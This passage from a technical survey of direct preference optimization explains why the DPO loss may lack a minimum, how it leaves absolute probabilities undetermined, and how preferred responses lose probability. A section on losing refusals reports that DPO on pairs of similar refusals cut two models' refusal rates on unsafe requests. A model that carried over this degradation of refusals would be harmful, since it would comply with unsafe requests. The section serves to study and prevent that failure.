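The thousand other labels do not help, because none of them involves the third option. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any fixed sample size above 500, there is a problem with three options in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted rewards have a higher population loss than the true rewards, by an arbitrarily large margin. The classical result that the estimates converge to the true rewards as data accumulate still holds, because it assumes that the probability of each pair stays fixed as the sample grows. Here, the problem changes with the sample size, and the rare comparison becomes rarer as the sample grows, so it is still likely to occur only once.

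Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF may be more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model or stop training it early, so it remains underfitted and its rewards never become infinite. Zhu and colleagues likewise cite the observation that developers can generally train a reward model for only one pass over the data before its loss on held-out comparisons starts to rise. The first stage therefore produces finite rewards, although its own loss may have no minimum. With finite rewards, the KL-penalized objective of the second stage always has exactly one optimal policy, as its closed-form solution shows.

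In the running example, suppose reward-model training stops with rewards of 1 for $y_w$, −1 for $y_l$ and 0 for $y_u$. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives them probabilities of about 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. If training had continued until the rewards were 5, −5 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.993, 0.00005 and 0.007. This second policy is also an optimum, but it is almost as extreme as one that DPO might reach on its way to an infinite gap. The KL penalty ensures that an optimum exists, but whether that optimum is moderate depends on how large the rewards were when the first stage stopped.

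DPO can also be stopped early, and Azar and colleagues mention this as a possible safeguard. However, early stopping in DPO fixes the policy directly, whereas in RLHF it fixes a reward function, which then gives the policy a definite target regardless of the path the optimizer takes. Fisch and colleagues keep this advantage of explicit rewards without returning to reinforcement learning by training the policy to reproduce the reward differences of a separate model. Because any real-valued reward implies preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, these differences are always finite.

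## Why the loss leaves the absolute probabilities open

Even if something keeps the preference gap finite, the gap does not determine how often the model gives either response. In the three-response example, suppose a policy gives $y_w$, $y_l$ and $y_u$ probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing the first two by 100 and giving the freed probability to $y_u$ produces a second policy, with probabilities of 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.9901. Both policies have a loss of $\log 1.1 \approx 0.0953$, because $y_w$ is ten times as probable as $y_l$ under each, even though the second gives the preferred response only nine times in a thousand.

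Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination. An early statement of the algebra behind it comes from Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*. If we multiply both labelled probabilities by the same factor $M$, it cancels in the gap:

$$\beta \log \frac{M\,\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{M\,\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

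$M$ can be any positive number that leaves some probability for the other responses. Starting from (0.9, 0.09, 0.01), $M$ must be below about 1.01.

Changing $M$ changes the implicit reward of the unlabelled response relative to the other two. Under the first policy, the implicit reward of $y_w$ is 4.50 higher than that of $y_u$, and under the second it is 4.70 lower. No label involves $y_u$, so the data give no reason to prefer either policy, even though their expected rewards may differ greatly. With the hidden rewards assumed earlier ($\log 3$, 0 and $\log 2$), the expected rewards are about 1.00 and 0.70. If $y_u$ were gibberish with a reward of −5, they would be 0.94 and −4.94, and the loss would still be 0.0953 for both policies.

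The weight on each pair's gradient also depends only on the gap. Guo and colleagues point out that this weight, $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, approaches zero as the gap widens, whatever the absolute probabilities are. It is 1/11 for both policies above. Once the gap is wide, the loss therefore does almost nothing to restore probability that the preferred response has lost.

Trained models are often checked by counting how often the policy's preference gap has the right sign on held-out comparisons. This accuracy does not distinguish the two policies above either, since both score 100% on the example's single label. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* analyses this measure and warns that it does not establish that the generated responses have improved, because both responses in a pair can lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction.

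### Either failure without the other

Underdetermination and a missing minimum often occur together, but they are separate failures. Four small datasets show every combination of the two at $\beta = 1$ with a uniform reference model. A, B and C again stand for $y_w$, $y_l$ and $y_u$.

| Labels | Does the loss have a minimum? | Do the gaps fix the policy? | Policies that attain or approach the lowest loss |
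|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | No | No | Approaches $(p, 0, 1-p)$ for any $p$ above 0 |
| A beats B three times, B beats A once | Yes | No | $(3t, t, 1-4t)$ for any $t$ between 0 and 1/4 |
| A beats B, B beats C | No | Yes | Approaches (1, 0, 0) |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | Yes | Yes | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

The existence of a minimum depends on the direction of the labels, through the cycle condition, but whether the gaps determine the policy depends only on which responses the labels connect. Two responses are in the same group if a chain of comparisons links them, regardless of which response won each comparison. The gaps determine the probability ratios within a group but not the group's total probability. With $c$ groups, counting each unlabelled response as its own group, $c - 1$ of these totals are free, because they must sum to 1. In the first two rows, the groups are {A, B}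 and {C}, so one total is free. In the last two rows, there is only one group, so the gaps and normalization together determine the policy.

A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, shows both failures at once. Suppose the preferred response in each pair comes from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected one, independently, from a distribution $\pi_l$. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then proportional to

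$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds. With the example's single label, $\pi_w$ puts all its probability on $y_w$ and $\pi_l$ all of its on $y_l$. The fraction is then 1/0 for $y_w$, which is the infinite gap, and 0/0 for $y_u$, which is the open level.

### Where the probability can end up

For disjoint pairs, Corollary 1 of Fisch and colleagues requires only that a global minimizer give rejected responses zero probability and preferred responses more than zero. The probability of the preferred responses can be arbitrarily small, so almost all the probability may lie on unlabelled responses.

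It may also lie on the preferred response. The two policies in each row of the table below have the same loss, apart from rounding in the last digits.

| Loss | Moving towards $y_w$ | Moving towards $y_u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0953 | (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) | (0.009, 0.0009, 0.9901) |
| 0.00995 | (0.99, 0.0099, 0.0001) | (0.00099, 0.0000099, 0.9990) |
| 0.0010 | (0.999, 0.000999, 0.000001) | (0.0000999, 0.0000000999, 0.9999) |

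The left column approaches a policy that always gives the preferred response. The right column approaches (0, 0, 1), which is not a global minimizer under the corollary because $y_w$ has zero probability there. But the loss still tends to zero along that column, because the probability of $y_l$ falls to zero faster than that of $y_w$.

Fisch and colleagues compare this to an odd kind of overfitting. An overfitted model normally reproduces its training examples too readily, but here the model may fit the labels perfectly and almost never produce anything like the good responses in the data. Earlier work had shown that minimizers could put some probability on responses outside the data. Fisch and colleagues add that minimizers can leave the preferred responses with almost no probability. Their corollary describes only what the loss permits. It also permits a solution with all its probability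 on $y_w$, which is how a schematic illustration elsewhere in the paper shows the DPO solution.

Even when comparisons connect all the responses, the loss may not determine a single limiting policy if it has no minimum. Suppose the only responses are A, B and C, and that A beats B and C beats B. The two gaps then determine the policy, so its probabilities cannot be rescaled without changing a gap. But the loss approaches zero whenever B's probability does, provided A and C each keep some probability, and the limit can split the probability between A and C in any proportion.

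### One equation for two probabilities

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, reach the same diagnosis by treating DPO as classification. For each pair, the policy's implicit rewards define a probability that $y_w$ is the winner, and training fits this probability to a target $1-\varepsilon$. Ordinary DPO uses a hard label, $\varepsilon = 0$. If the policy hits the target, then

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} = \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

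This is one equation in two unknowns, $\pi(y_w)$ and $\pi(y_l)$. If $y_w$ and $y_l$ were the only possible responses, their probabilities would also have to sum to one, and the two equations would determine both. With a third possible response, the two probabilities only have to sum to at most one, which isn't enough to determine them.

The solutions form a line segment. When $\pi(y_w)$ is plotted against $\pi(y_l)$, the allowed values fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The equation describes a straight line through (0, 0), where the unlabelled responses have all the probability. In the example, the target of 10/11 requires $y_w$ to be ten times as probable as $y_l$. The segment then runs from (0, 0), which is excluded, to the point where $y_w$ has probability 10/11, $y_l$ has 1/11 and $y_u$ has 0. Both policies from the start of this section lie on this segment. As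 $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the line rotates towards the edge of the triangle where $\pi(y_l) = 0$.

A finite target for the gap therefore solves only one of the two problems. Asadi and colleagues use the same framework for several variants of DPO, including identity preference optimization, which has a finite target. Jiang and colleagues had also objected that identity preference optimization keeps the ratio of the two probabilities near its reference value but doesn't keep either probability near its own reference value. They think the data almost never provide enough constraints to make the optimal policy unique.

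### A KL penalty on labelled responses only

The reward objective from which DPO is derived has exactly one optimal policy, so it may seem strange that the loss has lost this property. The second argument of Asadi and colleagues helps to explain it. They replace the KL penalty in that objective with a sum over the set $S$ of labelled responses:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \sum_{y \in S} \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

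We can solve this by setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, with a multiplier $\mu$ to keep the total at one. A labelled response with positive probability must satisfy $r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0$. Subtracting this condition for one labelled response from the same condition for another eliminates $\mu$ and shows that the difference in rewards equals the difference in implicit rewards. The standard derivation of DPO substitutes this identity into the Bradley-Terry model, so the altered objective leads to the same DPO loss as the original one.

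The two objectives have different solutions, however. Let $\hat r$ be the highest reward of any unlabelled response. Unless the labelled rewards are so high that the labelled responses take all the probability, each labelled response receives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r(y) - \hat r)/\beta - 1},$$

and the rest goes to the best unlabelled response (or in any proportion to several, if they tie). With the example's hidden rewards, this gives $y_w$ a probability of 0.184, $y_l$ 0.061 and $y_u$ 0.755. The solution of the original objective was (1/2, 1/6, 1/3). In both, $y_w$ is three times as probable as $y_l$, so no number of comparisons between those two responses could tell the solutions apart.

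In the altered solution, the probability of $y_w$ falls from 1/3 to 0.184, although $y_w$ has the highest reward of the three. This happens because the restricted penalty, unlike a KL divergence, can be negative, so removing probability from labelled responses can raise the objective. Here the penalty is −0.213, while the full KL divergence for the same policy is 0.404, because it also counts the extra probability on $y_u$. According to the formula, a labelled response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\hat r$ by more than $\beta$. Asadi and colleagues prove that any labelled response whose reward is no higher than $\hat r$ ends with at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. They expect this condition to hold often, because a prompt has a few labelled responses and an enormous number of others, one of which is probably at least as good.

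Deriving the DPO loss from the altered objective shows that nothing in the loss enforces the penalty outside the labelled responses. But the same loss also follows from the original objective, whose solution makes $y_w$ more probable, so the derivation does not show that DPO solves the altered objective. The bound therefore applies to the altered objective and cannot prove that preferred responses must lose probability in DPO. Asadi and colleagues make a stronger claim. They write that they have proved the reduction for DPO, and they count the bound among the very few theoretical results that explain the falls researchers have measured in training.

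One of their measurements also suggests that training does not use all the freedom the loss allows. They ran DPO on the UltraFeedback data with several values of $\beta$, starting from the initial checkpoint of the language model Zephyr-7B, and estimated the KL divergence from the reference model by sampling 32 responses to each test prompt. Larger values of $\beta$ gave smaller divergences, even though $\beta$ does not restrain unlabelled responses in the loss. Their explanation is that DPO gives the model little incentive to move probability among responses that are very unlike the labelled ones. The result is also compatible with the claim by Fisch and colleagues that $\beta$ affects only how fast training approaches a degenerate policy, because every real run stops after a finite number of steps.

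### Outside the data's support

In their study of sampling quality, Kim and colleagues prove that underdetermination affects even the population loss, where each covered pair in effect has infinitely many labels. The cause is therefore the support of the data, meaning the set of responses that can appear in a comparison, rather than small samples. If we multiply any minimizer's probabilities on the support by a common factor that keeps their total below one, and distribute the remainder over the other responses in any way, we get another minimizer.

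If judges compare only $y_w$ with $y_l$ and prefer $y_w$ with probability 3/4, the policies that minimize the loss are $(3t, t, 1-4t)$. The solution of the original reward objective has $t = 1/6$, and the solution of the altered objective has $t \approx 0.061$. The developers wanted the first, but the loss has the same value at both.

The freedom can be even larger than this result suggests. If judges compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, all four responses are in the support, but the probabilities in each pair can be scaled by a separate factor without changing the loss.

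*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on the fact that the target policy's probability ratios identify it uniquely. This is true with full coverage, when the ratios between all responses are known. If the ratios are known only within separate groups of responses, they identify the policy only up to one factor per group.

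Kim and colleagues describe the effect on optimization as a flat plateau. The reference model gives positive probability to practically any text, but the data cover only a small part of that text, and the loss doesn't depend on how the policy distributes probability over the rest. Pan and colleagues point out that the rest may include high-reward responses. They also state as a theorem that a gradient step on the DPO loss doesn't change the probability of a response that is absent from the data.

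For a normalized policy, that is true of the response's score but not its probability. Suppose each response in the example has a free score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Gradient descent raises the score of $y_w$, lowers the score of $y_l$ by the same amount and doesn't change the score of $y_u$. Once the first two scores have each moved by 1, the policy is (0.665, 0.090, 0.245), and $y_u$ has lost about a quarter of its probability even though no judge rejected it.

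### What more labels can fix

More labels on a pair that judges have already compared can give the loss the minimum it lacked if the labels disagree, but they don't determine the absolute probabilities of the two responses. After three labels for $y_w$ and one for $y_l$, a thousand more would give a more accurate estimate of the ratio between the two probabilities, but still wouldn't determine how large either one is.

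Fixing the level takes labels that connect the pair to something else. Suppose that, besides those four labels on $y_w$ and $y_l$, five judges compare $y_w$ with $y_u$, and three of them choose $y_w$. The best policy must now make $y_w$ three times as probable as $y_l$ and one and a half times as probable as $y_u$. Only (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) does both, and this is the solution of the reward objective. Nobody had to compare $y_l$ with $y_u$. (The labels here match the true preference probabilities exactly, which nine labels seldom would.)

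No practical dataset could connect all of a language model's possible responses through comparisons. Linking $n$ responses takes at least $n - 1$ comparisons, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ responses of ten tokens.

Kim and colleagues recommend adding better responses to the data and repeating DPO in rounds, each time collecting new comparisons and using the latest policy as the new reference model. If the new responses come from the current policy, judges see the text it now tends to produce and can reject any that has become common without their approval. This works less well after a collapse, because two samples from the policy (0.009, 0.0009, 0.9901) would both be $y_u$ 98% of the time, and comparing a response with itself yields no information.

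Shared parameters can also fix the absolute probabilities without further labels. The one-parameter policy used earlier, with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, has a loss of 0.0953 at only one point, (0.706, 0.071, 0.223). This result comes from the restriction to one parameter and doesn't depend on the judges' opinion of $y_u$. A log-linear policy with more parameters than labels always has some direction in parameter space that leaves every gap unchanged. In a large network, the probabilities of unlabelled responses therefore depend on the architecture, the starting point and the optimizer.

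## What training does when there is no minimum to reach

Every real training run stops after a finite number of steps, with finite weights and a finite preference gap. The missing minimum still affects the result, because the policy keeps moving as training continues, so whoever sets the number of steps is also choosing the policy. If the loss had a minimum, longer training would bring the policy closer to a fixed target, and past some point a few thousand extra steps would change little.

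### How fast the gap grows

For a single labelled pair, let $u$ be the logarithm of $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$ minus its value under the reference model, so that the preference gap is $d = \beta u$. Suppose $u$ is the only quantity that training can change. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, moves $u$ downhill on the loss $\log(1+e^{-\beta u})$ at a speed equal to the slope:

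$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta u}}.$$

The time $t$ is the learning rate added up over all steps. Multiplying both sides by $\beta(1+e^{\beta u})$ and integrating from $u = 0$ gives

$$d + e^{d} - 1 = \beta^2 t.$$

Once the gap is wide, $e^d$ outweighs the other terms on the left, so

$$d \approx \log(\beta^2 t), \qquad u \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log(\beta^2 t), \qquad \text{loss} \approx \frac{1}{\beta^2 t}.$$

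With a uniform reference model, the policy reaches a given ratio at these times:

| $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$ | Time at $\beta = 1$ | Time at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3 | 48.9 |
| 100 | 104 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 1,006 | 169 |
| $10^{10}$ | $10^{10}$ | 1,130 |

Late in training, the gap grows logarithmically, so each doubling of the training time adds only about 0.69 to it. But the same doubling multiplies the probability ratio by 2 at $\beta = 1$ and by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ at $\beta = 0.1$.

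A smaller $\beta$ therefore makes training slower up to a ratio of about 100 and much faster after that. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) write the strength of the update as $\beta(1-a)$, where $a = \sigma(\text{gap})$, and say that a larger $\beta$ weakens it once the policy separates the pair better than the reference model does. Under this formula, however, the weakening starts somewhat later. At a given probability ratio, raising $\beta$ strengthens the update until the gap reaches about 1.28, then weakens it.

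In a neural network, the speed of $u$ also depends on the squared length of the gradient of $u$ with respect to the weights. That length changes during training, so the exact logarithmic law holds only while it stays constant.

### Stopping time as a regularizer

Stopping early gives a finite gap, which is right only if judges prefer $y_w$ with one particular probability. At $\beta = 1$, a run that stops at $t = 11.3$ makes $y_w$ ten times as probable as $y_l$, which is the right ratio if that probability is 10/11. In the running example the true probability is 3/4, so the right gap is $\log 3$ and the right stopping time is 3.1. If the judges preferred $y_w$ 99% of the time, the right stopping time would be about 103. The dataset contains the same single label in both cases, so it contains no information about when to stop.

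Suppose a dataset contains one pair of each kind, each labeled once. Both gaps follow the same curve, so no stopping time is right for both pairs.

Shared parameters make the curves differ between pairs, but the differences don't reflect how strongly the judges preferred one response to the other. For a log-linear policy whose feature differences $z_i$ are orthogonal, each gap obeys the equation above with $\beta^2 \lVert z_i \rVert^2 t$ on the right. The gap therefore widens faster when the two responses in a pair have very different features than when their features are similar.

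Developers therefore tune the stopping point and $\beta$ together. In their summarization experiments, Fisch and colleagues trained on a set of 30,000 examples for 10,000 steps of 16 examples each, or about five passes. They tried seven values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100 and chose among the resulting models using a validation set. This is sensible, but the definition of the best policy then depends partly on the validation set.

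Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that logarithmic growth is not peculiar to one pair. They consider a linear model, a loss such as the logistic one, and data for which some direction widens every margin. If the step size is fixed and small enough, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows no faster than $\log\log t$. The loss falls like $1/t$. For log-linear DPO, $w$ is $\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$ and the examples are the vectors $\beta z_i$. The narrowest gaps then grow like $\log t$, and with a single pair the formula again gives $(1/\beta)\log t$ for the log-ratio.

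The loss does not determine which separating direction the weights take, but gradient descent converges to the one with the widest margin relative to the length of the weights, whatever the starting point. The length itself never converges. This does not affect a yes-or-no classifier, because its answers depend only on the direction. A language model samples its responses from probabilities that also depend on the length. As the weights grow in the same direction, the model can go from nearly matching the reference model to nearly always giving the same reply.

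This difference affects when to stop training. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, for 4,000 passes. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5 and the validation loss from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that a model is not necessarily getting worse when its validation loss rises, and advise developers to watch the error instead. Their advice does not apply to DPO, because accuracy on held-out comparisons can stay constant while the policy keeps becoming more extreme. The held-out loss is a better guide because it rises when gaps become too wide to match how often the judges disagree.

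The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as when training changes a single layer and the pattern of active units eventually stops changing. The widest-margin direction is also specific to gradient descent and close relatives such as gradient descent with momentum. In the same paper, Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, separated the data but ended up in a different direction.

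### When the preferred response gains

A growing gap is compatible with a rise or a fall in the probability of $y_w$, so the direction has to come from how the policy computes its probabilities. Take first the softmax policy with a free score for each response, where an update moves the scores of $y_w$ and $y_l$ by equal amounts in opposite directions. If $g = \beta\,\sigma(-\text{gap})$ is the speed of that change, then

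$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y_w) = g\,\big(1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)\big),$$

which is always positive. In the running example, training moves from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) towards (1, 0, 0), in the order $y_w$, $y_l$, $y_u$. The loss would be equally satisfied if almost all the probability went to $y_u$, but gradient descent with free scores never goes that way.

DPO training often lowers the probability that a language model gives to preferred responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even though training has lowered the loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. A single pair with free scores cannot produce this displacement, so the cause must lie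 in what responses share.

### A model that counts words

Fisch and colleagues show the effect of sharing in a bag-of-words model, which has one score per word and ignores word order. The probability of a response is the product of its words' probabilities. Let $\Delta$ be the vector of each word's count in $y_w$ minus its count in $y_l$. Every gradient step adds a multiple of $\Delta$ to the scores, so scores that start at zero always equal $\tau\Delta$, where $\tau$ grows during training.

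In an example with a four-word vocabulary, "good clear answer" is preferred to "bad clear answer". Training raises the score of "good", lowers the score of "bad" and leaves the other two words' scores at zero. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference model, the policy changes as follows.

| Time | $\tau$ | Loss | "good clear answer" | "bad clear answer" | "good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
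| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| 2.2 | 0.69 | 0.223 | 0.0219 | 0.0055 | 0.088 |
| 28.8 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.0086 | 0.00016 | 0.467 |
| 1,494 | 4 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 | 0.897 |

The preferred response first becomes more probable because "good" does. But as "good" gains probability, "clear" and "answer" lose it at every position. From $t = 2.2$ this loss outweighs the gain and the preferred response becomes less probable, falling below its starting probability by about $t = 10$. The string that ends up most probable is one that no judge saw. It contains only "good", the word that best distinguishes the two labelled responses.

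Two propositions by Fisch and colleagues generalize this. Proposition 2 gives an upper bound on the probability of $y_w$ that never rises during training, and strictly falls if the two responses differ in the counts of more than one word. In the example the bound is $e^{-2\tau}$. What falls at every step is the bound and not the probability itself, as the second row of the table shows. Proposition 3 compares $y_w$ with $\hat y$, the string that repeats the most distinguishing word. It is printed as a statement about probabilities, but the proof concerns their logarithms:

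$$\log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi(\hat y) = \tau k, \qquad k = c(y_w)\cdot\Delta - n \max_j \Delta_j \le 0,$$

where $c(y_w)$ holds the word counts of $y_w$ and $n$ is the length of the responses. In the example $k = -2$. If the responses had ten words and still differed in only one, $k$ would be $-9$, so responses that share most of their words fall behind faster.

Fisch and colleagues conclude that stopping training early enough to avoid overfitting pairs with similar responses will underfit pairs with distinct responses, so no single stopping time works for both.

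In a real language model, unlike the bag-of-words model, the probability of "clear" depends on the words before it. Words that two responses share before they first differ add the same amount to both log-probabilities, so they cancel out of the gap. The bag-of-words model shows how sharing can produce displacement, but its numbers are a poor guide to how much to expect in a transformer.

### The squeezing effect

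Ren and Sutherland look for the cause in the half of the DPO update that pushes the rejected response down. Suppose a policy gives $y_w$ a probability of 0.19, $y_l$ 0.01 and $y_u$ 0.80, and we take a gradient step of size 1 only to lower the log-probability of $y_l$. The step lowers the score of $y_l$ by 0.99 and raises the score of each other response by its current probability, which is 0.19 for $y_w$ and 0.80 for $y_u$. After normalization the policy is (0.114, 0.002, 0.884). Although the rejected response started with a probability of only 0.01, $y_w$ has lost 0.076, and that probability has moved to $y_u$, which was already the most probable response.

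In the squeezing effect, the rejected option loses probability and the most probable of the other options gains some. Ren and Sutherland prove this for a prediction of a single token. They present the rest of the effect as trends, not guarantees. Options with little probability tend to lose more of it, and the effect tends to be stronger if the distribution is already concentrated on a few options or if the rejected option was already unlikely.

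The full DPO update also pushes $y_w$ up, which can undo the effect completely. If both pushes act on the same scores, the terms that depend on current probabilities cancel, leaving a change of +1 for $y_w$ and −1 for $y_l$. The policy then becomes (0.391, 0.003, 0.606), which doubles the probability of $y_w$. Squeezing can lower the probability of the preferred response only where these terms do not cancel. They usually don't cancel for responses of many tokens, because once the two texts diverge, the update raises token probabilities in one context and lowers them in another. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that their account becomes more complicated when it includes both pushes and the order of tokens, and they leave that analysis to later work.

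Ren and Sutherland's measurements fit their theory. During DPO, the preferred and rejected responses both lost probability, and so did every variant of them that they tracked. During supervised fine-tuning, which only pushes the probability of responses up, the preferred responses rarely lost probability. They note that three other groups, led by Pal, Rafailov and Tajwar, had reported the joint decline in 2024. They also confirmed one of those groups' findings, that the decline is steeper when the model is fine-tuned for longer before DPO. This is consistent with squeezing, since longer fine-tuning makes the distribution more concentrated.

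Unlikely rejected responses are common in off-policy training, where the pairs come from another model or from people. DPO does not discount them, because it measures the gap against the reference model. The gap is therefore zero at the start, and the update has an initial weight of one half, even if both models give $y_l$ a probability of $10^{-30}$. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, also traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already handles well. It finds that the weight often fails to shrink their gradient enough, even when the loss is small.

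If unlikely rejected responses are the problem, making them more likely before DPO should help. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tests this by extending the data used to train the model before DPO. The probabilities of the other responses still fell, but more slowly.

### Similar responses

Razin and colleagues trace the cause to the model's internal representations. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and keeps another vector, the unembedding, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of the two. To widen the gap between the scores of two single-token responses, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the score of any other token whose unembedding points in that direction, even if the token means something quite different.

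An example with one-number vectors shows the mechanism. Suppose the preferred token "No" has an unembedding of −1, the rejected token "Never" has −2, and the unlabelled token "Yes" has 1. The hidden embedding starts at 0, which makes all three tokens equally probable, and training changes only this number. The unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is +1, so training raises the hidden embedding. When it reaches 1, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313, and the probabilities are 11.4% for "No", 4.2% for "Never" and 84.4% for "Yes". At 3, the loss is 0.049 and the probability of "Yes" is 99.7%.

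In this example, "No" loses probability from the first step. Early stopping could have prevented displacement of the preferred response in the word-counting model, but here the only way to prevent it is not to train at all.

Real models behave similarly. Razin and colleagues used prompts that state an opinion and ask the model to answer in one token whether it agrees. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then, in each run, applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the probability of the preferred token before DPO and after its largest fall, averaged over ten prompts.

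| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Before | After largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to harmless variants, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, it often went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it output "Yes", and training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probability of "No" and "Never". Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to having many training examples or tokens, or to the fine-tuning before DPO. Here it occurred with one example and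 one token, and in models without that fine-tuning, so none of these is necessary for displacement.

For longer responses, the theory leads to a score for each pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the preferred response and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one, then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

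Roughly, the first term measures how much pushing down the probability of $y_l$ also lowers that of $y_w$, and the second measures how much pushing up the probability of $y_w$ raises it. The score is an approximation that needs testing, because the derivation treats the hidden embeddings as free parameters and replaces some coefficients with 1 on the grounds that they are mostly positive in practice.

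To test whether CHES predicts displacement, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset by their CHES scores and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a subset's scores, the more probability the preferred responses lost, without exception, and on the low-scoring subsets they gained probability. The subsets were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. Pal's group had suggested that the cause was the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, but ranking the pairs by that number did not predict displacement.

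Pairs with high CHES scores often have a rejected response longer than the preferred one. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have a positive dot product, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. CHES therefore partly measures length rather than similarity of meaning.

### Losing refusals

The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and sampled two responses to each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. Another model labeled the responses. The researchers ranked refusals above compliance and used a reward model to break ties. They then ran DPO on these pairs solely to make the models refuse.

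The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the preference pair were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another is much like training it to prefer "No" to "Never", and here it shifted probability from refusals to compliant responses.

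When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rates dropped again. The remedy therefore requires discarding at least 85% of the data, which is expensive if people labelled it. Human-labelled pairs from a separate collection, with responses from many different models, caused no displacement even without filtering.

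Because of the squeezing effect, Ren and Sutherland favour on-policy pairs, sampled from the model itself, so that the rejected response is not too unlikely. But the pairs that destroyed the refusals were on-policy, and the ones from other models were safe. These results can both be right, because sampling from the model avoids very improbable rejected responses, but a model that nearly always refuses will produce two refusals, which are too similar. A dataset needs a rejected response that the model might plausibly give and that differs clearly from the preferred one.

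Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has made many models better at following instructions, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting. Their experiments used models from 2024 with at most eight billion parameters. The mechanism does not depend on model size, but the percentages describe only the models they tested.

### Divergence, displacement and the optimizer

Displacement, a fall in the preferred response's probability, does not show that the loss has no minimum. With identity preference optimization (IPO), the loss for one labelled pair has a minimum because IPO sets a finite target for the gap. Razin and colleagues still found similar displacement when they repeated the single-token and UltraFeedback experiments with IPO. A loss without a minimum also does not always cause displacement, because the pair with free scores has such a loss and its preferred response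 gains probability throughout.

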